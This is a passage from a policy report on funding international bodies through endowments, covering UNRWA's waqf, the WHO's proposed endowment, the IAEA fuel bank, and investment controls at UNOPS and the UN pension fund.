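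The Islamic Development Bank, which is owned by OIC members, would manage UNRWA's waqf and pass the profits to the agency's core budget. Governments, companies and individuals could all contribute. The plan had some advantages over an ordinary appeal. Many Muslims regard giving to a waqf as a religious act whose merit continues as long as the asset produces income, and the bank could reassure donors who did not want to give their capital to a UN agency.

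#### The money that did not arrive

UNRWA's announcement included no target for the fund. In June 2019 Turkey promised $1 million to the fund and $10 million directly to UNRWA. At a 4% payout, the $1 million would produce about $40,000 a year.

Five years later the waqf still lacked enough capital to begin work, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Working Group* (2024). In February 2024 the heads of UNRWA and the OIC wrote to a group of OIC members asking for contributions, but no new capital followed. The two organisations then planned to reconsider the waqf's strategy and objectives.

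The OIC's *Resolutions on the Cause of Palestine* (2025) show that foreign ministers were still asking for contributions in June 2025. They also requested a report on all funds for the Palestinians, including the capital of each, so they may not have known the sums themselves. In the same resolution, the ministers praised Turkey for giving UNRWA $15 million in cash and 60,000 tons of flour in 2024. This was far more for immediate needs than Turkey had promised for the endowment.

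Other likely donors were reducing even their yearly support. UNRWA's head, Philippe Lazzarini, told the Arab League that in 2025 Arab countries' contributions fell by 90% and made up only 3% of what the agency received (JNS, *Arab donations down 90% since last year, UNRWA head says*, 2025).

The fund's religious form was probably not the obstacle. In 2022 the UN's main refugee agency, UNHCR, started a similar endowment with the Islamic Development Bank and the bank's solidarity fund. By the end of 2025 this endowment had secured $120 million towards a goal of up to $500 million, according to UNHCR's *Global Islamic Fund for Refugees (GIFR)*. It contributed $500,000 to help Sudanese refugees in 2025 and approved about $5 million in projects for 2026. UNHCR's partners included a Saudi government aid agency and the charity Islamic Relief USA. Because UNHCR and the bank were founding partners,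 the endowment did not have to begin with a general appeal to governments.

UNRWA may be harder to endow because nobody knows how long it will last. The UN set it up in 1949 as a temporary agency, and the General Assembly renews its mandate for a few years at a time. Unlike a donor who funds this year's schools, a donor who gives permanent capital has to consider what will happen to the money if the agency closes or transfers its work to governments.

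#### UNRWA's finances since 2018

In 2023 donors pledged $1.46 billion to UNRWA, the most it had ever raised, but it needed $952 million more. The agency had no operating reserve and put off paying its suppliers. In early 2024 Israel alleged that UNRWA staff had taken part in the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, and 16 donors suspended funding worth $438 million, just over half of the agency's expected income. By the end of July all of them except the United States had resumed funding.

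Governments promised $878 million for 2025, of which UNRWA received $839 million, according to UN News (2026). L'Orient Today's *UN chief says UN agency for Palestinian refugees nearing 'breaking point'* (2026) gives a lower figure of $829 million, about a quarter of the $3.3 billion the agency said it needed. By mid-2026 UNRWA was still $100 million short. It had reduced its service hours by 20%, cut the pay of local staff and left 15% of its international posts empty.

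The Secretary-General's 2017 report also urged the General Assembly to give UNRWA more money from the UN's regular budget, and this proposal has achieved more than the waqf. For 2024 the Assembly provided $71.5 million for the agency's management, $30 million more than the year before. An endowment would need about $1.8 billion to pay out $71.5 million every year. However, the United States paid nothing to the regular budget in 2025.

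The United Nations' *UNRWA Strategic Assessment* (2025), a review for the Secretary-General, concluded that UNRWA's financial model had never been sustainable and that the agency faced possible "disorderly collapse". It set out four possible futures, none of them an endowment: doing nothing, reducing services, creating an executive board to secure funding for several years at a time, and gradually transferring services to host governments and the Palestinian Authority.

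### The WHO's $50 billion proposal

President Trump announced in January 2025 that the United States would leave the WHO. In February the WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, told journalists he wanted to create a $50 billion endowment. He called the idea "early-stage" and did not explain where the capital would come from (*WHO eyes $50b endowment fund to fill looming US gap*, a Bloomberg report in China Daily, 2025). Tedros expected the fund to earn 3% to 5% a year, or $1.5–2.5 billion (Devex's *WHO chief eyes idea of a $50B endowment fund*).

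The United States gave the WHO almost $1.3 billion in 2022 and 2023, or about $650 million a year. Tedros's plan would have provided at least twice as much each year. At a 4% payout, $50 billion would provide $2 billion a year, nearly enough to cover the WHO's main budget for 2026–2027, which is $4.2 billion over two years. He was therefore proposing to end the WHO's reliance on most of its donors, not only on the United States.

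The WHO's revenue in 2025 was $3.1 billion, including $2.6 billion in voluntary contributions, according to Think Global Health, a publication on global health policy. If voluntary contributions continued at that rate and the WHO spent none of them, it would take about 19 years to build a $50 billion endowment.

Tedros named the Wellcome Trust, a British foundation that funds health research, as an example of a well-run endowment. It had investments worth about $47 billion. The WHO owns nothing comparable to the drug company that Henry Wellcome, the founder, left the trust when he died in 1936. The trust built its endowment by selling the company's shares and investing the proceeds over several decades, rather than by collecting money from governments.

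A much smaller endowment could still have been useful because the WHO has little money it can spend as it chooses. In 2025, donors earmarked all but 8% of the $2.5 billion in voluntary money that supported its programmes. The remaining $200 million or so was fully flexible or tied only to a broad theme. A $5 billion endowment could have doubled that $200 million.

#### What member states did instead

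In 2020–2021 members' assessed contributions covered only 16% of the WHO's budget. In 2022 members agreed to raise them to half of the core budget by 2030–2031. In May 2025 they approved a 20% increase, the second in two budgets (WHO (2025)).

The 20% rise in dues was valuable but modest. Dues made up about 13% of the WHO's revenue, or roughly $400 million a year, so the rise would bring in about $80 million a year, an eighth of what the United States had been giving. An endowment with a 4% payout would need $2 billion to produce the same income.

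The WHO adjusted mostly by spending less. Its members cut the planned 2026–2027 budget of $5.3 billion by $1.1 billion, or about $550 million a year. The organisation reduced its headquarters from 67 departments to 36, and its workforce shrank by nearly 10% in 2025, to 8,569 people. Even after the cuts, it was almost $1 billion short in May 2026. A smaller budget does make it easier for dues to reach the 50% target.

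Higher dues also leave the WHO exposed to late payment. Members owed it $184 million in dues, according to its report to the 2026 World Health Assembly. The United States owed three-quarters of the amount unpaid for 2025, and another 46 countries had not paid that year's dues on time.

The endowment had no visible role in these decisions. When members approved the higher dues, the WHO listed its other fundraising efforts: a separate foundation, a wider group of donors and a fundraising round. Think Global Health's account of the WHO's finances after the May 2026 assembly describes budget cuts, arrears and restricted donations, but no endowment. Tedros may still be discussing the idea with possible donors, but he has little time left to pursue it because members will choose his successor by May 2027.

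### Why bodies seek capital at the worst time

An endowment needs capital worth 20 to 30 times the yearly income it provides, so replacing even one large donor takes more money than most international bodies have ever raised.

| Income to replace | Amount a year | Capital needed at a 4% payout |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign partners' funding for AU peace operations, 2025 | $53 million | $1.3 billion |
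| US contributions to UNRWA before the 2018 cut | $350 million | $8.8 billion |
| UNRWA income at risk from suspensions in early 2024 | $438 million | $11 billion |
| US contributions to the WHO, 2022–2023 average | $650 million | $16 billion |
| UNRWA's core budget, 2024 | $880 million | $22 billion |
| Voluntary contributions to the WHO, 2025 | $2.6 billion | $65 billion |

A funding crisis makes an endowment more attractive but harder to fund. In 2026 a donor with $100 million could have closed UNRWA's funding gap for the year. If the donor had put the money into the waqf instead, the agency would have received $4 million that year, leaving a gap of $96 million. The payouts would take 25 years to add up to the original gift. For a body that may have to close schools next month, spending the money at once is usually the better choice.

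After a large donor leaves, the remaining donors also face more requests for yearly support. Those who care most about the organisation are the most likely to give to an endowment, but the organisation needs their money to pay salaries. A government that contributes capital also gives up some influence.

Supporters of endowments can reply that capital may come from people and institutions that would never pay yearly costs. A foundation might make one large gift but refuse an open-ended commitment. A wealthy individual might want a permanent memorial, and a development bank might give its name and some of its profits to a fund it manages. In these cases an endowment would bring in new money without taking any from the yearly budget.

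UNHCR's refugee fund is the best evidence for this argument, although its $120 million is still less than a quarter of the goal. The AU's experience is less encouraging. Private donors had provided only 2% of the Peace Fund's capital by mid-2024. That year the African Export-Import Bank pledged $210 million over three years, by far the largest pledge from outside the member governments. Standard Bank and Ethiopian Airlines pledged $1 million each. If the Export-Import Bank had paid even a third of its pledge into the endowment by February 2026, the balance should have been well above $400 million. It was not, so either the bank had paid little by then or its money was for other uses.

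UNRWA has many private supporters, but they have given for immediate needs. Between October 2023 and May 2024, during the war in Gaza, it raised more than $125 million from private donors, including 141,000 individuals. The joint appeal for the waqf raised nothing in the same period. People who respond to pictures of a famine want their money to buy food, and they are unlikely to give to a fund that would spend 4% of it each year.

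Governments have been the main source of capital at the Crop Trust too. A private donor may have more effect by offering a large sum on condition that governments add to it, as happened with the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear fuel bank.

African governments' contributions to the Peace Fund give some support to the view that donors will fund capital when they will not fund yearly costs. The governments put about $390 million into the fund but left foreign partners to pay for the peace operations in the 2025 budget. That sum could have paid for those operations for more than seven years. By endowing the fund instead, the governments gained a smaller income that should last much longer, but they continued to depend on Europe in the meantime.

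The AU and UNHCR both began raising capital before the aid cuts of 2025, while Tedros made his proposal after the WHO learned it would lose its largest donor. UNRWA's waqf was conceived before the American cut but approved after it, when the agency was already short of money. Timing is only part of the explanation, because the AU also set a far smaller target than the WHO, one its members could reach without help from a superpower.

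## The IAEA fuel bank, paid for in advance

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, and proposals for an AI verification body often take it as a model. It pays for its inspections mainly from yearly dues, but it funded a store of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan from a separate budget of about $150 million, which donors had promised before the agency approved the plan.

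### What the bank is for

Most power reactors run on low-enriched uranium, which contains a few per cent of the isotope uranium-235. A plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it enough for a bomb. A country that fears losing its foreign fuel supply has a legitimate reason to build such a plant. The bank is meant to remove that reason. It can hold 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, about three reloads for a large reactor, for sale to countries that cannot buy fuel elsewhere. According to Rauf (2015), who coordinated the IAEA's planning for the bank until 2012, the bank is too small to disturb the commercial market, which supplies more than 380 reloads a year.

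The bank is useful only if no single government can block the supply of fuel. Uranium often comes with conditions, called "flags", and a supplier state may require its consent before the material is transferred. Such a condition would have let a supplier block a sale in the kind of dispute the bank exists for. In 2009 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, said the agency would buy only uranium free of conditions that conflicted with the bank's purpose. Some supplier states later wanted to keep their right of consent, and the IAEA's secretariat objected. Russia gave up that right over a separate reserve of its own uranium at Angarsk, in Siberia, which the IAEA can release under agreed criteria.

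### A matching pledge

In September 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a private American organisation, offered the IAEA $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett. The offer required member states to add $100 million, or uranium of the same value, and the IAEA to approve the fuel bank. Sam Nunn, the former US senator who led NTI, had first suggested that states match the gift one to one. According to NTI's *The IAEA LEU Bank* (2017), Buffett insisted on two to one because he wanted governments to do more than express support.

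Buffett also set a two-year deadline, so that early pledges would not be tied up indefinitely. When the United Arab Emirates joined in August 2008, states were still $35 million short, and NTI had already extended the deadline to September 2009, according to NucNet's *UAE Pledges USD 10 Million For International Fuel Bank Initiative*. The European Union then promised up to €24.4 million, worth about $32 million at the time. Kuwait more than covered the remaining few million in March 2009. He agreed to three one-year extensions, presumably because the IAEA's approval took longer than raising the money.

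| Donor | Date of pledge | Amount received |
|---|---|---|
| NTI | September 2006 | $50 million |
| United States | December 2007 | $49.54 million |
| Norway | February 2008 | $5 million |
| United Arab Emirates | August 2008 | $10 million |
| European Union | December 2008 | €22.8 million |
| Kuwait | March 2009 | $10 million |

Kazakhstan also gave $400,000, and the World Nuclear Transport Institute, an industry body, gave €10,000, according to NTI's *IAEA LEU Bank Donors*. Almost all the promised money arrived, unlike the capital for UNRWA's waqf.

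The match gave governments a deadline and made small pledges more valuable, since Kuwait's $10 million met the financial condition for Buffett's $50 million. It is unclear how much governments would have given without it. Norway's representative on the IAEA's board called the contribution "not a difficult decision", because the bank reduced the incentive to build enrichment plants. The Emirates had chosen to run their reactors on imported fuel. A matching pledge probably works best when governments already want the project but need a reason to pay soon.

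### What the money did not settle

NTI left the bank's location, structure and rules to the IAEA. Some member states feared that the bank was part of a plan to deny them the right to enrich uranium. This was especially sensitive for developing countries considering nuclear power, because they would be the ones encouraged to buy fuel instead of making it. In January 2010 the secretariat assured members that a country could use the bank without giving up enrichment. By that summer the IAEA had gone months without formally discussing the proposal, which worried Nunn.

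Some governments also disliked a private organisation proposing what the IAEA should do. When the board voted on 3 December 2010, NTI's president and a colleague had passes to the meeting but listened from an empty office elsewhere in the building. Of the 35 members, 28 voted in favour, six abstained and one was absent. Voluntary contributions covered the whole project, so the governments that abstained did not have to pay for something they distrusted. That may have made them less likely to vote against it.

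The board set four criteria for releasing fuel:

- The supply of fuel to a nuclear power plant has been interrupted.
- The country cannot replace it on the market, from another government or by other means.
- It has a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which opens all its nuclear material to IAEA checks, and is complying with it.
- It has signed a supply agreement and paid the full cost of restocking the bank.

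NTI adds that the interruption must not have a technical or commercial cause. The restocking payment maintains the 90-tonne stock, much as a spending rule is meant to preserve an endowment's principal. Politics can still affect access, because the model supply agreement excludes a country while the board is considering a safeguards problem there, and the governments on the board decide which problems to consider.

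Kazakhstan was the only country that formally offered to host the bank. Negotiating the host agreement took almost three and a half years, which Rauf blames on both sides' inexperience and the IAEA's demands. The two sides signed it in August 2015. Kazakhstan leases the building to the IAEA for one euro a year, provides security and pays for safeguards on the fuel.

Kazakhstan is landlocked, and its main rail route to a port crosses several thousand kilometres of Russia. In June 2015 Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation, signed a transit agreement with the IAEA and promised to let the fuel through without interference or taxes. A transit agreement with China in April 2017 added a second route. Kazakhstan's state uranium company delivered 28 cylinders of uranium enriched at a Russian plant to the bank, according to Law in Action's *The Nuclear Fuel Bank is Up and Running*. The IAEA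 owns this uranium outright but depends on a neighbouring country's railway to deliver it.

Governments pledged the money within two and a half years of Buffett's offer, but the first fuel did not arrive until October 2019, thirteen years after the offer.

### How long the money will last

In 2015 Yukiya Amano, ElBaradei's successor, said the $150 million would cover the fuel bank's first ten years of operation, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA and Kazakhstan agree to create nuclear fuel bank*. Two years later Arms Control Today said it would last 20 years, as did NucNet when the first uranium arrived. Counting from October 2019, the money would last until 2029 on the first estimate and 2039 on the second.

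The second looks more realistic. Rauf expected the uranium, its cylinders and its transport containers to cost at least $130 million, leaving at most $20 million to run the bank. In 2024 the bank's expenses were only €0.7 million, according to the IAEA's *The Agency's Financial Statements for 2024* (2025). If costs stayed at that level, $20 million would last about 26 years, even without interest.

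The bank also received €0.6 million in 2024. If all of this was interest earned at the agency's average rate, the bank had about €16 million left. The interest would then have covered most of the year's costs, though this depended on fairly high rates.

With a real return of 4%, the bank would need about €9.5 million to cover these running costs for 20 years and €17.5 million to cover them permanently. The difference is small compared with the price of the uranium, which the IAEA had to buy only once. An inspectorate has to pay its staff every year, so permanent funding would add far more to the sum it needs. At $100 million a year, it would need about $1.36 billion for 20 years and $2.5 billion for a permanent endowment.

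Governments may find the smaller sum easier to approve and like having a set date to judge the results before paying again. But that date also gives them influence. A body whose money runs out in 2039 has to start asking for more several years earlier, and the obvious donors to ask are those that gave most the first time. NTI and the United States each supplied about a third of the fuel bank's money. The bank is less exposed to this influence than an inspectorate would be, because many donors could afford €0.7 million a year.

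Pre-funding has also made it harder for donors to oversee the bank. Rauf complained in 2015 that the secretariat, citing confidentiality, had not given the board a detailed financial plan, and that donors had failed to demand one. He wanted donors to consider an independent audit. Because they had already promised their money, they could not easily threaten to withhold next year's payment to get answers.

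Kazakhstan's agreement to host the fuel bank may expire well before the money runs out. The agreement is valid for ten years and took effect in January 2017. If the term runs from then, the two sides need to extend it by January 2027.

### Inspections on yearly dues

In 2024 the IAEA spent €164.4 million, about 40% of its regular budget, on nuclear verification. This was more than 200 times what it spent on the fuel bank. The regular budget comes mainly from assessed contributions. Members have since allowed it no increase, even for inflation, so verification spending is probably still similar. Voluntary contributions pay for additional work, but Mayhew and Kirsten (2023) point out in *Navigating the IAEA Budget Process* that the budget has not kept up with what members ask the agency to do.

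The United States and China together owe 45% of the IAEA's dues, and both have paid late. In September 2023 Rafael Grossi, who heads the IAEA, warned that it would run out of money within a month, saying "I will not be able to pay salaries". Members owed more than €200 million, and 44% of them were in arrears (World Nuclear News, *IAEA to run out of money within weeks, Grossi warns*). The United States and China were the biggest debtors (The Japan Times, 2023). Most of the money eventually arrived. At the end of 2024 members owed €48.8 million, and the agency had collected 97% of that year's dues.

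The problem returned in November 2025, when Grossi reported a serious cash shortage, according to the EU (2025). In June 2026 he told the board that the agency could pay for its operations only until mid-August. More than half the members had not yet paid, including some of the largest contributors, according to the EU's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026).

The IAEA could run short of money even though it held €931.4 million in cash and investments at the end of 2024, because much of that was for named purposes, including the fuel bank. In 2023 Grossi thanked the American ambassador for letting the agency use some money "in a creative way" to get through the month, which suggests that the United States had released funds meant for something else. Earmarking protects a project's funding, but an agency that needs the money to pay salaries may have to ask the donor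 for permission.

The IAEA's secretariat has proposed raising the agency's cash reserve to a twelfth of the regular budget, and the EU supports this. Based on 2024 figures, the reserve would be about €35 million, less than a fifth of what the United States and China together owe each year.

In APLN's *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, published in September 2026, John Carlson and John Tilemann call the delays "bullying behaviour" that could influence the agency's priorities. Tilemann was chief of staff to two heads of the IAEA. Carlson and Tilemann do not mention any demand that either government has attached to its payment, so the delays are weaker evidence of deliberate withholding than the American conditions at the UN. As at the UN, a member that falls more than two years behind can lose its vote. They think this rule has been enough to prevent long defaults,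 though not late payment.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, a smaller inspectorate, is already cutting back. In November 2026 it was missing a quarter of its €83 million budget, mainly because the United States had not paid its full dues. Its head told staff that operations would pause in December, and it may have to suspend the destruction of banned munitions in Syria, according to *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026).

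### Why members share the cost of inspections

Carlson and Tilemann still want inspections to rely on assessed dues, with every member paying its fair share in full and on time. Almost every country benefits from knowing that its neighbours are not secretly building nuclear weapons, and the IAEA cannot withhold that benefit from countries that do not pay. If contributions were voluntary, each government would have a reason to let others pay. Carlson and Tilemann also warn that voluntary money can give donors too much influence over the agency's work and make it look less neutral. An inspected country could more easily dismiss a finding if its rivals had paid for the inspection.

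These are good reasons not to let a few volunteers pay for inspections, but they do not rule out an endowment. Members could split a single capital payment on the same scale as their dues. The cost would be a much bigger obstacle, since covering the IAEA's verification budget at a 4% payout would take an endowment of about €4.1 billion, nearly ten years of its assessed dues. Today's taxpayers would also pay for inspections that protect people decades from now, while later governments paid little or nothing.

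Large contributors also prefer yearly dues because they can use them to limit spending. Since the 1960s the main Western contributors have consulted in the Geneva Group to restrain the budgets of international bodies. In the 1980s they began to insist on zero growth after inflation, and later on zero nominal growth, which amounts to a yearly cut in real terms. The policy continued while the IAEA took on difficult inspections in Iraq and Iran. An endowed inspectorate could have kept spending its own income whatever the group decided.

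## Who controls the investments at UNOPS and the UN pension fund

An endowed body is less exposed to yearly budget votes, but it depends on whoever invests its capital. UNOPS, the UN's project services office, lost $58.8 million by lending to companies linked to one businessman. The UN Joint Staff Pension Fund held $107.4 billion at the end of 2025 and has earned more than its long-term target. Neither is an endowment, but both invested capital, and the pension fund had controls that UNOPS lacked.

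### How UNOPS came to have money to invest

UNOPS buys goods, builds infrastructure and manages projects for other UN bodies, development banks and governments. It has had to support itself since it became independent of the UN Development Programme in 1995 (Lynch, 2025, *Former UN official awaits extradition to US on bribery charge*). Clients pay UNOPS a fee for each project, and it adds any surplus to its reserves, which grew from $159 million in 2017 to $360 million in 2021.

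Lynch attributes the growth to a new strategy of investing in development projects. The growth more likely came from fees, because the main companies UNOPS invested in paid it only about $6.2 million in 2021 and defaulted the next year. UNOPS's clients had already paid for their projects, so they had little reason to follow what it did with the surplus.

### The S3i loans

Through a programme called Sustainable Infrastructure Impact Investments (S3i), UNOPS used its own money to start projects that it hoped would attract private investors. It planned wind farms and more than a million affordable homes across six countries. Vitaly Vanshelboim, the deputy head of UNOPS, found the partners and later ran the programme.

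UNOPS lent $58.8 million to three companies connected to David Kendrick, a British businessman. It provided another $3.3 million to We Are The Ocean, which also had ties to him, according to the United Nations Dispute Tribunal's *Vanshelboim v. Secretary-General of the United Nations* (2024). The tribunal hears cases that UN staff bring against their employer. The loans alone equalled 16% of UNOPS's 2021 reserves and 37% of its 2017 reserves.

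UNOPS took no security for the loans, so it had no claim on land or equipment if the companies failed to pay. In Kenya, Ghana and Pakistan, land would be provided only if the companies built homes, and they built none. In April 2022 they defaulted on $63.6 million, including interest and fees. In an endowment with a 4% payout, the $58.8 million would have provided about $2.4 million a year.

### How the loans won approval

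Formally, a committee reviewed each proposal and Grete Faremo, who headed UNOPS, made the final decision, but Vanshelboim supervised most of the committee's members and dominated its meetings. Few members knew how to assess such complicated deals, and UNOPS did not hire outside experts. Members described extreme pressure to decide quickly, sometimes with hardly any documents and sometimes with far too many. When asked to explain how S3i chose its partners, Vanshelboim called the exercise "unnecessary and borderline humiliating".

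Faremo told investigators that she had trusted him and had never been closely involved in operational details. Colleagues credited him with saving UNOPS from bankruptcy years earlier, and some called him "Mr. UNOPS".

Vanshelboim had not told the committee or Faremo about his private dealings with Kendrick. He had signed an agreement to advise Kendrick in return for interest-free loans of up to $500,000 a year and $2 million in total, which he did not have to repay until after he left the UN. Kendrick also agreed to sponsor the tennis career of Vanshelboim's son. The UN valued the benefits to Vanshelboim and his family at more than $3.1 million. He disputed some of the amounts but admitted accepting benefits without disclosing them. In a note for UNOPS's files in March 2019, he had written that he knew of no real or perceived conflict of interest with Kendrick's housing company.

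KPMG's Finnish office audited the programme and found that it had largely bypassed UNOPS's normal procedures. Lynch reports that the audit also found that the money had gone to companies controlled by a single family.

In October 2024 the United Nations Dispute Tribunal concluded that Vanshelboim had defrauded UNOPS and that his misconduct had caused the loss. It reasoned that UNOPS would not have made the loans if he had disclosed his interest. For the same reason, it did not hold him liable for $4.8 million in unpaid interest and fees, which UNOPS could have earned only by making the loans.

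Vanshelboim argued that the loans were a collective decision and that UNOPS had caused the loss by pulling out too early. The tribunal replied that the companies had defaulted before UNOPS withdrew, but it accepted that others shared some of the blame. It described some committee members as "less than diligent" and thought that Faremo's deference to Vanshelboim might make her liable too. Faremo resigned in 2022 and had faced no charges by October 2025.

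### Recovery and criminal proceedings

UNOPS more than doubled its budget for recovering the money, from $8 million to $17.2 million. The UN Board of Auditors told governments in February 2026 that UNOPS had spent $9 million by the end of 2024 and recovered nothing (United Nations, 2026, transcript). The companies paid $6.2 million in 2021, which some accounts count as recovered, but they paid it before the default, and UNOPS had already deducted it from the interest and fees they owed.

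The tribunal held Vanshelboim liable for the whole $58.8 million and allowed the UN to withhold his pension until it recovered the debt. That gives the UN some leverage, but no UN pension is worth close to $58.8 million. He appealed, and in October 2025 the United Nations Appeals Tribunal (2025) referred the case to its full bench, which was still deliberating when the session ended.

Spain arrested Vanshelboim in March 2025 on a warrant from a federal court in New York. In October its National High Court approved his extradition on three of the six US charges: bribery, wire fraud and money laundering (AP's *Spain to extradite former UN official accused of accepting millions in bribes*). His lawyers argued that he had diplomatic immunity and that the case was political. A panel of 20 judges rejected these arguments and left the final decision to the Spanish government, according to RusSpain's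 *Spain Approves Extradition of Former UN Official to US in Bribery Case*. One judge dissented because he wanted the UN to confirm first that immunity did not apply.

The charges are unproven, and a US court would still have to try them. The argument over immunity shows why an international body should not count on prosecution to protect its capital. Its officials usually have immunity for official acts and may live outside the country that wants to try them.

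UNOPS has since separated the treasury staff who make investments from those who check them, and in May 2025 it replaced its old review committee with one that follows projects throughout their life. The auditors' latest findings suggest that the problems with its controls went beyond S3i. On one large infrastructure project, where $62.1 million of spending is in dispute, UNOPS had not carried out a review that the old committee had required.

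### How the pension fund divides responsibility

The General Assembly created the pension fund in 1949 for staff of the UN and other international organisations. The UN Secretary-General is responsible for its investments and has a fiduciary duty to invest in the interests of its members and pensioners. He delegates this task to a representative, who runs the fund's Office of Investment Management. As of mid-2026 the representative was Robert van der Zee.

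The representative makes the investment decisions but must consult an Investments Committee and consider comments from the Pension Board, according to UNJSPF's *Financial statements for the year ended 31 December 2025* (2026). A separate chief executive collects contributions and approves pension payments under the board's authority. The officials who pay pensions therefore cannot decide where to invest the money, and the investment office cannot change what a pensioner receives.

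The UN pension fund aims to earn 3.5% a year after inflation. It chooses its investments using asset-liability studies, which project contributions and pensions decades ahead and test how well different mixes of shares, bonds and other assets would cover the difference. A committee on solvency advises the Pension Board on this work. An endowment could use similar studies, treating its planned payouts, including any expected growth in costs, as its liabilities.

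The fund earned 4.2% a year after inflation over the fifteen years to the end of 2025, according to the *Audit of cash management in the Office of Investment Management* (2026) by OIOS, the UN's internal oversight office. At that rate, $100 would have grown to about $185 in constant prices, compared with $168 at the target rate.

The fifteen-year return looks better because the period begins after the crash of 2008. But the period also includes 2022, when share and bond prices fell together and the fund lost roughly 15%. The fund could wait for markets to recover because working staff and their employers kept paying contributions, whereas an endowment has such income only if donors keep giving.

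### Disputes at the fund and the people watching it

The pension fund has also had serious disputes. In 2025 the Dispute Tribunal found that the UN had wrongfully dismissed a senior investment officer in retaliation for warning about risky changes to investment policy. It ordered the UN to reinstate the officer or pay two years' net base salary, plus $40,000 for moral harm and breaches of due process, according to XUNICEF News and Views' *A Tribunal Judgment Throws Light on a Deeper Management Issue at UNJSPF* (2025). The finding of retaliation does not establish whether the policies cost the fund money, or how much.

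In another case, a senior investment officer challenged a UN decision against him over confidential and commercially sensitive information given to the media. The United Nations Appeals Tribunal (2025) dismissed his appeal. An investment body has to keep some of its plans secret from other traders, so staff need a safe way to report mistakes internally.

Critics have also questioned the fund's relations with outside firms. *They Warned of Millions Lost in the Pension Fund* (2025), a blog post hostile to the fund's management, links to a Geneva Solutions report on ethics concerns over an investment chief's move to a contractor. A manager who hopes to work for a contractor has a reason to favor it, even if nobody breaks a rule.

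These disputes became public partly because staff and retirees follow the fund closely. If it runs short of money, they may face higher contributions or less generous benefits. Staff representatives sit on the Pension Board, and one board member publicly raised concerns about ethics and transparency after the retaliation ruling.

An endowment for a public purpose has no group like this. The Crop Trust's donors have given their money away, and many have stopped attending meetings. The farmers who benefit from its seed collections are unlikely to read its accounts. An endowed body's staff would notice a smaller payout, but they also have reason to favour high spending now over preserving the capital for their successors. Such a body therefore needs formal safeguards even more than a pension fund does.

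### Safeguards for invested capital

A written mandate sets out the purpose of the money, the assets that managers may buy and the risks they may take. The pension fund's investment policy, for example, requires its main cash portfolio above all to preserve capital and keep money available. A similar rule for UNOPS's reserves would have ruled out unsecured loans to private housing and energy companies. Vanshelboim's task was to find partners and develop projects that would attract investors, which gave him more reason to make deals than to turn them down.

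Spending and investment should be separate. S3i was a development programme and an investment portfolio, and Vanshelboim promoted both. If UNOPS had given the investment decision to people outside the programme, he could still have recommended Kendrick's companies, but he could not have pressured subordinates to approve them. Separation would also have made it harder to excuse a weak investment by pointing to the homes it might provide.

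An open tender would have required UNOPS to compare Kendrick's companies with others and give reasons for choosing them. The Crop Trust held a tender before it gave its whole endowment to one firm. From 2022 to 2024, UNOPS still awarded contracts worth $608 million without a formal competition, and the auditors found that some lacked a sufficient justification. A body also has to keep checking prices after it appoints a firm. OIOS found that the pension fund traded some restricted currencies only with its custodian and had not documented why.

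If UNOPS had capped its exposure to any one borrower at 10% of its reserves, it could have lent that borrower at most $36 million, even with reserves at their 2021 level. That would have reduced the loss by almost $23 million. The cap would have had to treat companies under common control as one borrower. Otherwise, each of Kendrick's three companies could have borrowed $36 million.

Someone also has to enforce the limits. The pension fund limited one of its cash accounts to 15% of the fund's total cash. The account exceeded this limit at the end of ten out of twelve quarters between 2023 and 2025, and OIOS found no evidence that the investment office had noticed. The fund's trading software checked only some of the rules, and staff knew little about the others. The breach was minor because the account held only about 0.3% of the fund's assets, and OIOS thought the limit was probably too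 low. Failing to enforce a limit on loans to one company could cost the fund far more.

An independent custodian keeps its own record of the securities it holds, so a manager cannot easily invent an asset or transfer one to a friend. The pension fund compares its records with its custodian's every business day, and independent auditors test the custodian's controls. UNOPS had only promises from its borrowers, with no securities for a custodian to hold. A rule limiting it to assets a custodian could hold would have excluded the S3i loans. However, custody does not protect against losses when a manager honestly buys a bad share.

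UNOPS's record shows the limits of ordinary audits. The Board of Auditors gave it a clean opinion on its accounts every year from 2012 to 2024, including the years in which it made and lost the S3i loans. A clean opinion means that the accounts are fairly presented; it does not cover whether a loan was wise. To stop the loans, auditors would have had to examine, before any money was paid out, how UNOPS chose its borrowers. At the pension fund, OIOS carried out seven audits in 2025, including two of the investment office.

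The pension fund publishes its returns every quarter alongside a benchmark. UNOPS could have published a yearly list of S3i's borrowers, their owners, the sums they owed and the homes they had completed. Governments could then have seen that one man's companies had received most of the money and built nothing. The losses became widely known through press reports in April 2022, the month of the default.

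UNOPS's conflict-of-interest rule required Vanshelboim to disclose his dealings with Kendrick, but he ignored it. Most of the safeguards above would have worked without his cooperation, which is their main advantage over a duty to disclose.

### Political direction of the portfolio

Governments may also demand that a body sell certain holdings, such as shares in tobacco or arms companies, or that it invest in a particular country. Some restrictions are hard to avoid. The pension fund's trading system checks trades against a list of sanctioned parties, and a fund based on Islamic law cannot hold ordinary bonds. The Crop Trust chose its own restriction when it committed its portfolio to net-zero emissions.

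The cost of an exclusion depends on the size of the excluded group and how well it performs. Let w be the group's share of the market, X its return and Y the return on everything else. The whole market earns wX + (1 − w)Y, so a fund that leaves out the group falls short of the market by

w(X − Y)

If arms companies make up 5% of the market and return 20% in a year when everything else returns 6%, excluding them costs the fund 0.7 percentage points of return. For a $2.5 billion endowment, that is $17.5 million in one year. If arms companies do worse than the rest of the market, the fund gains from excluding them. A few small exclusions are therefore unlikely to ruin an endowment, although a long list could leave it with an unbalanced portfolio.

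The greater danger may be political. Once a body has agreed to sell one company's shares because a government objected, other governments can ask it to sell others. Each decision would offend someone, and a large contributor could use the portfolio as another way to pressure the body. The body could reduce this risk by writing any exclusions into its founding agreement and requiring a large majority to change them.

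Demands to invest in the host country can be more expensive. Suppose a host government persuades a $2.5 billion endowment to put a fifth of its capital into local projects that earn 1% after inflation, while the rest earns 4%. The overall return falls to 3.4%, and the income the fund can safely spend falls from $100 million a year to $85 million. The host will also have some control over the projects holding the body's money if the two later quarrel.

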